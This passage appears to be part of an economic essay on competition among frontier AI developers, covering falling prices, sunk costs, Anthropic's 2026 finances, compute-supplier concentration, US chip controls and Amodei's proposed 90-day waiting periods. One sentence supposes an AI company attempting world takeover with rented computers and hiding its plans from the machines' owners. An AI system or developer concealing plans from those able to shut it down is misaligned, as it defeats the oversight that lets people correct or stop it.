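Competition has already affected prices. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1, even though it is better and faster (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Lower running costs may explain part of the cut, but a company without serious rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on. In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived (main figures in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper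 tools thrive*). Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Returns to intelligence are low for customers with such tasks, because a slightly worse model is good enough.

Interconnects argues that the leader still has something to sell because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A bank might pay far more for a model that finds a security flaw before a thief does than for a better meeting summary.

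High development costs limit how many companies can compete for such customers. Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose customers pay a total of $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year. At most four companies can cover their costs. If competition cuts the $40 billion to $20 billion, only two can. A larger market does not necessarily support more companies, because they may spend the extra money trying to build a better model. If the $40 billion and the $10 billion both double, the limit is still four.

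The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In industries where firms can attract customers by spending more on quality or advertising, a few large firms often remain however much the market grows. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They found that the leading developers compete fiercely, but that economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Unlike the giant firm in *Organizing Intelligence*, this kind of concentration does not require large numbers of agents to coordinate well.

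Customers' own AI agents could intensify competition if they make it easier to shop around, as Hadfield and Koh expect. An agent could test several models every morning and send its work to the cheapest adequate one, regardless of brand. But this would reduce every supplier's profits and might leave fewer of them able to pay for the next model.

Anthropic's accounts show both high demand and high costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But it had an operating loss of $567 million, or 3 per cent of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. In August it had still expected a profit by one of its own measures. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that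 convert into shares, so it is weak evidence about whether selling AI is profitable.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. When it first sold shares to the public in November, it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*). This covers only 9 per cent of the commitments, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing.

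These commitments make it hard for the leading company to withdraw its best model from sale and use it only for research. Doing so would slow imitators, but customers would move to a rival whose model was almost as good, and the money for computers would run out. A company could still do this if a government funded it or if the hidden model earned money another way, such as by trading on financial markets.

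The suppliers of computing power are concentrated too. By late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Even these companies are stretching their finances. Amazon's capital spending exceeded $77 billion in a single quarter, more than twice its cash flow, as Linford (2026) reported in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents computers to it and now competes with it through Ergo. An AI company that tried to take over the world with rented computers would have to hide its plans from the computers' owners, who could switch the machines off.

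### Chip controls and proposed waiting periods

Governments can also widen or narrow a lead. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies had been renting them in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, describe the rule as closing a loophole and expect the next steps to depend on Congress and the president.

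Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It could then fall much further behind between releases. If the leaders keep up a steady pace, a model that starts 64 days behind is about eight months behind after half a year and fourteen months after a full year. With fewer chips, each new model would probably also start further behind.

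The controls would weaken an important source of spillover for everyone, because the best open models are Chinese. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the best open model in December would have been six months behind instead of three. The controls make it more likely that one country will dominate, but they don't give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google an advantage over one another. They also give China a reason to develop its own chips, which could reduce their effect over time.

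In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that when a leading company develops a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also called for outside testing and for government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

If every company had to wait, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, but its advantage in ability would shrink. Suppose each generation takes three months and doubles a model's ability. A company three months ahead then has a model twice as capable as its rival's. If a 90-day wait stretches each generation to six months, the same lead makes its model only 1.4 times as capable. The wait would also set a minimum generation time, which in Ord's model is enough to prevent ability from becoming infinite in a finite time.

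The effect on leads would depend on how the law defined a much stronger model. If it compared each model with the developer's own previous one, leader and follower would both have to wait. But a follower that was only catching up would not have to wait if the law compared each model with the best in the world. A 90-day wait for the leader would then use up almost all of its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind in December. Developers in countries without such a law would gain the same advantage under either definition. Amodei's proposal is therefore easier for the United States to accept if chip controls first give its companies a longer lead, or if China adopts the same rule and lets others check that it complies.

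According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to keep out competitors. Risk assessments and outside tests do cost small companies a larger share of their income than they cost large ones. But a rule that applied only to the strongest models would mostly burden Anthropic and its closest rivals, at least until a newcomer built a comparable model.
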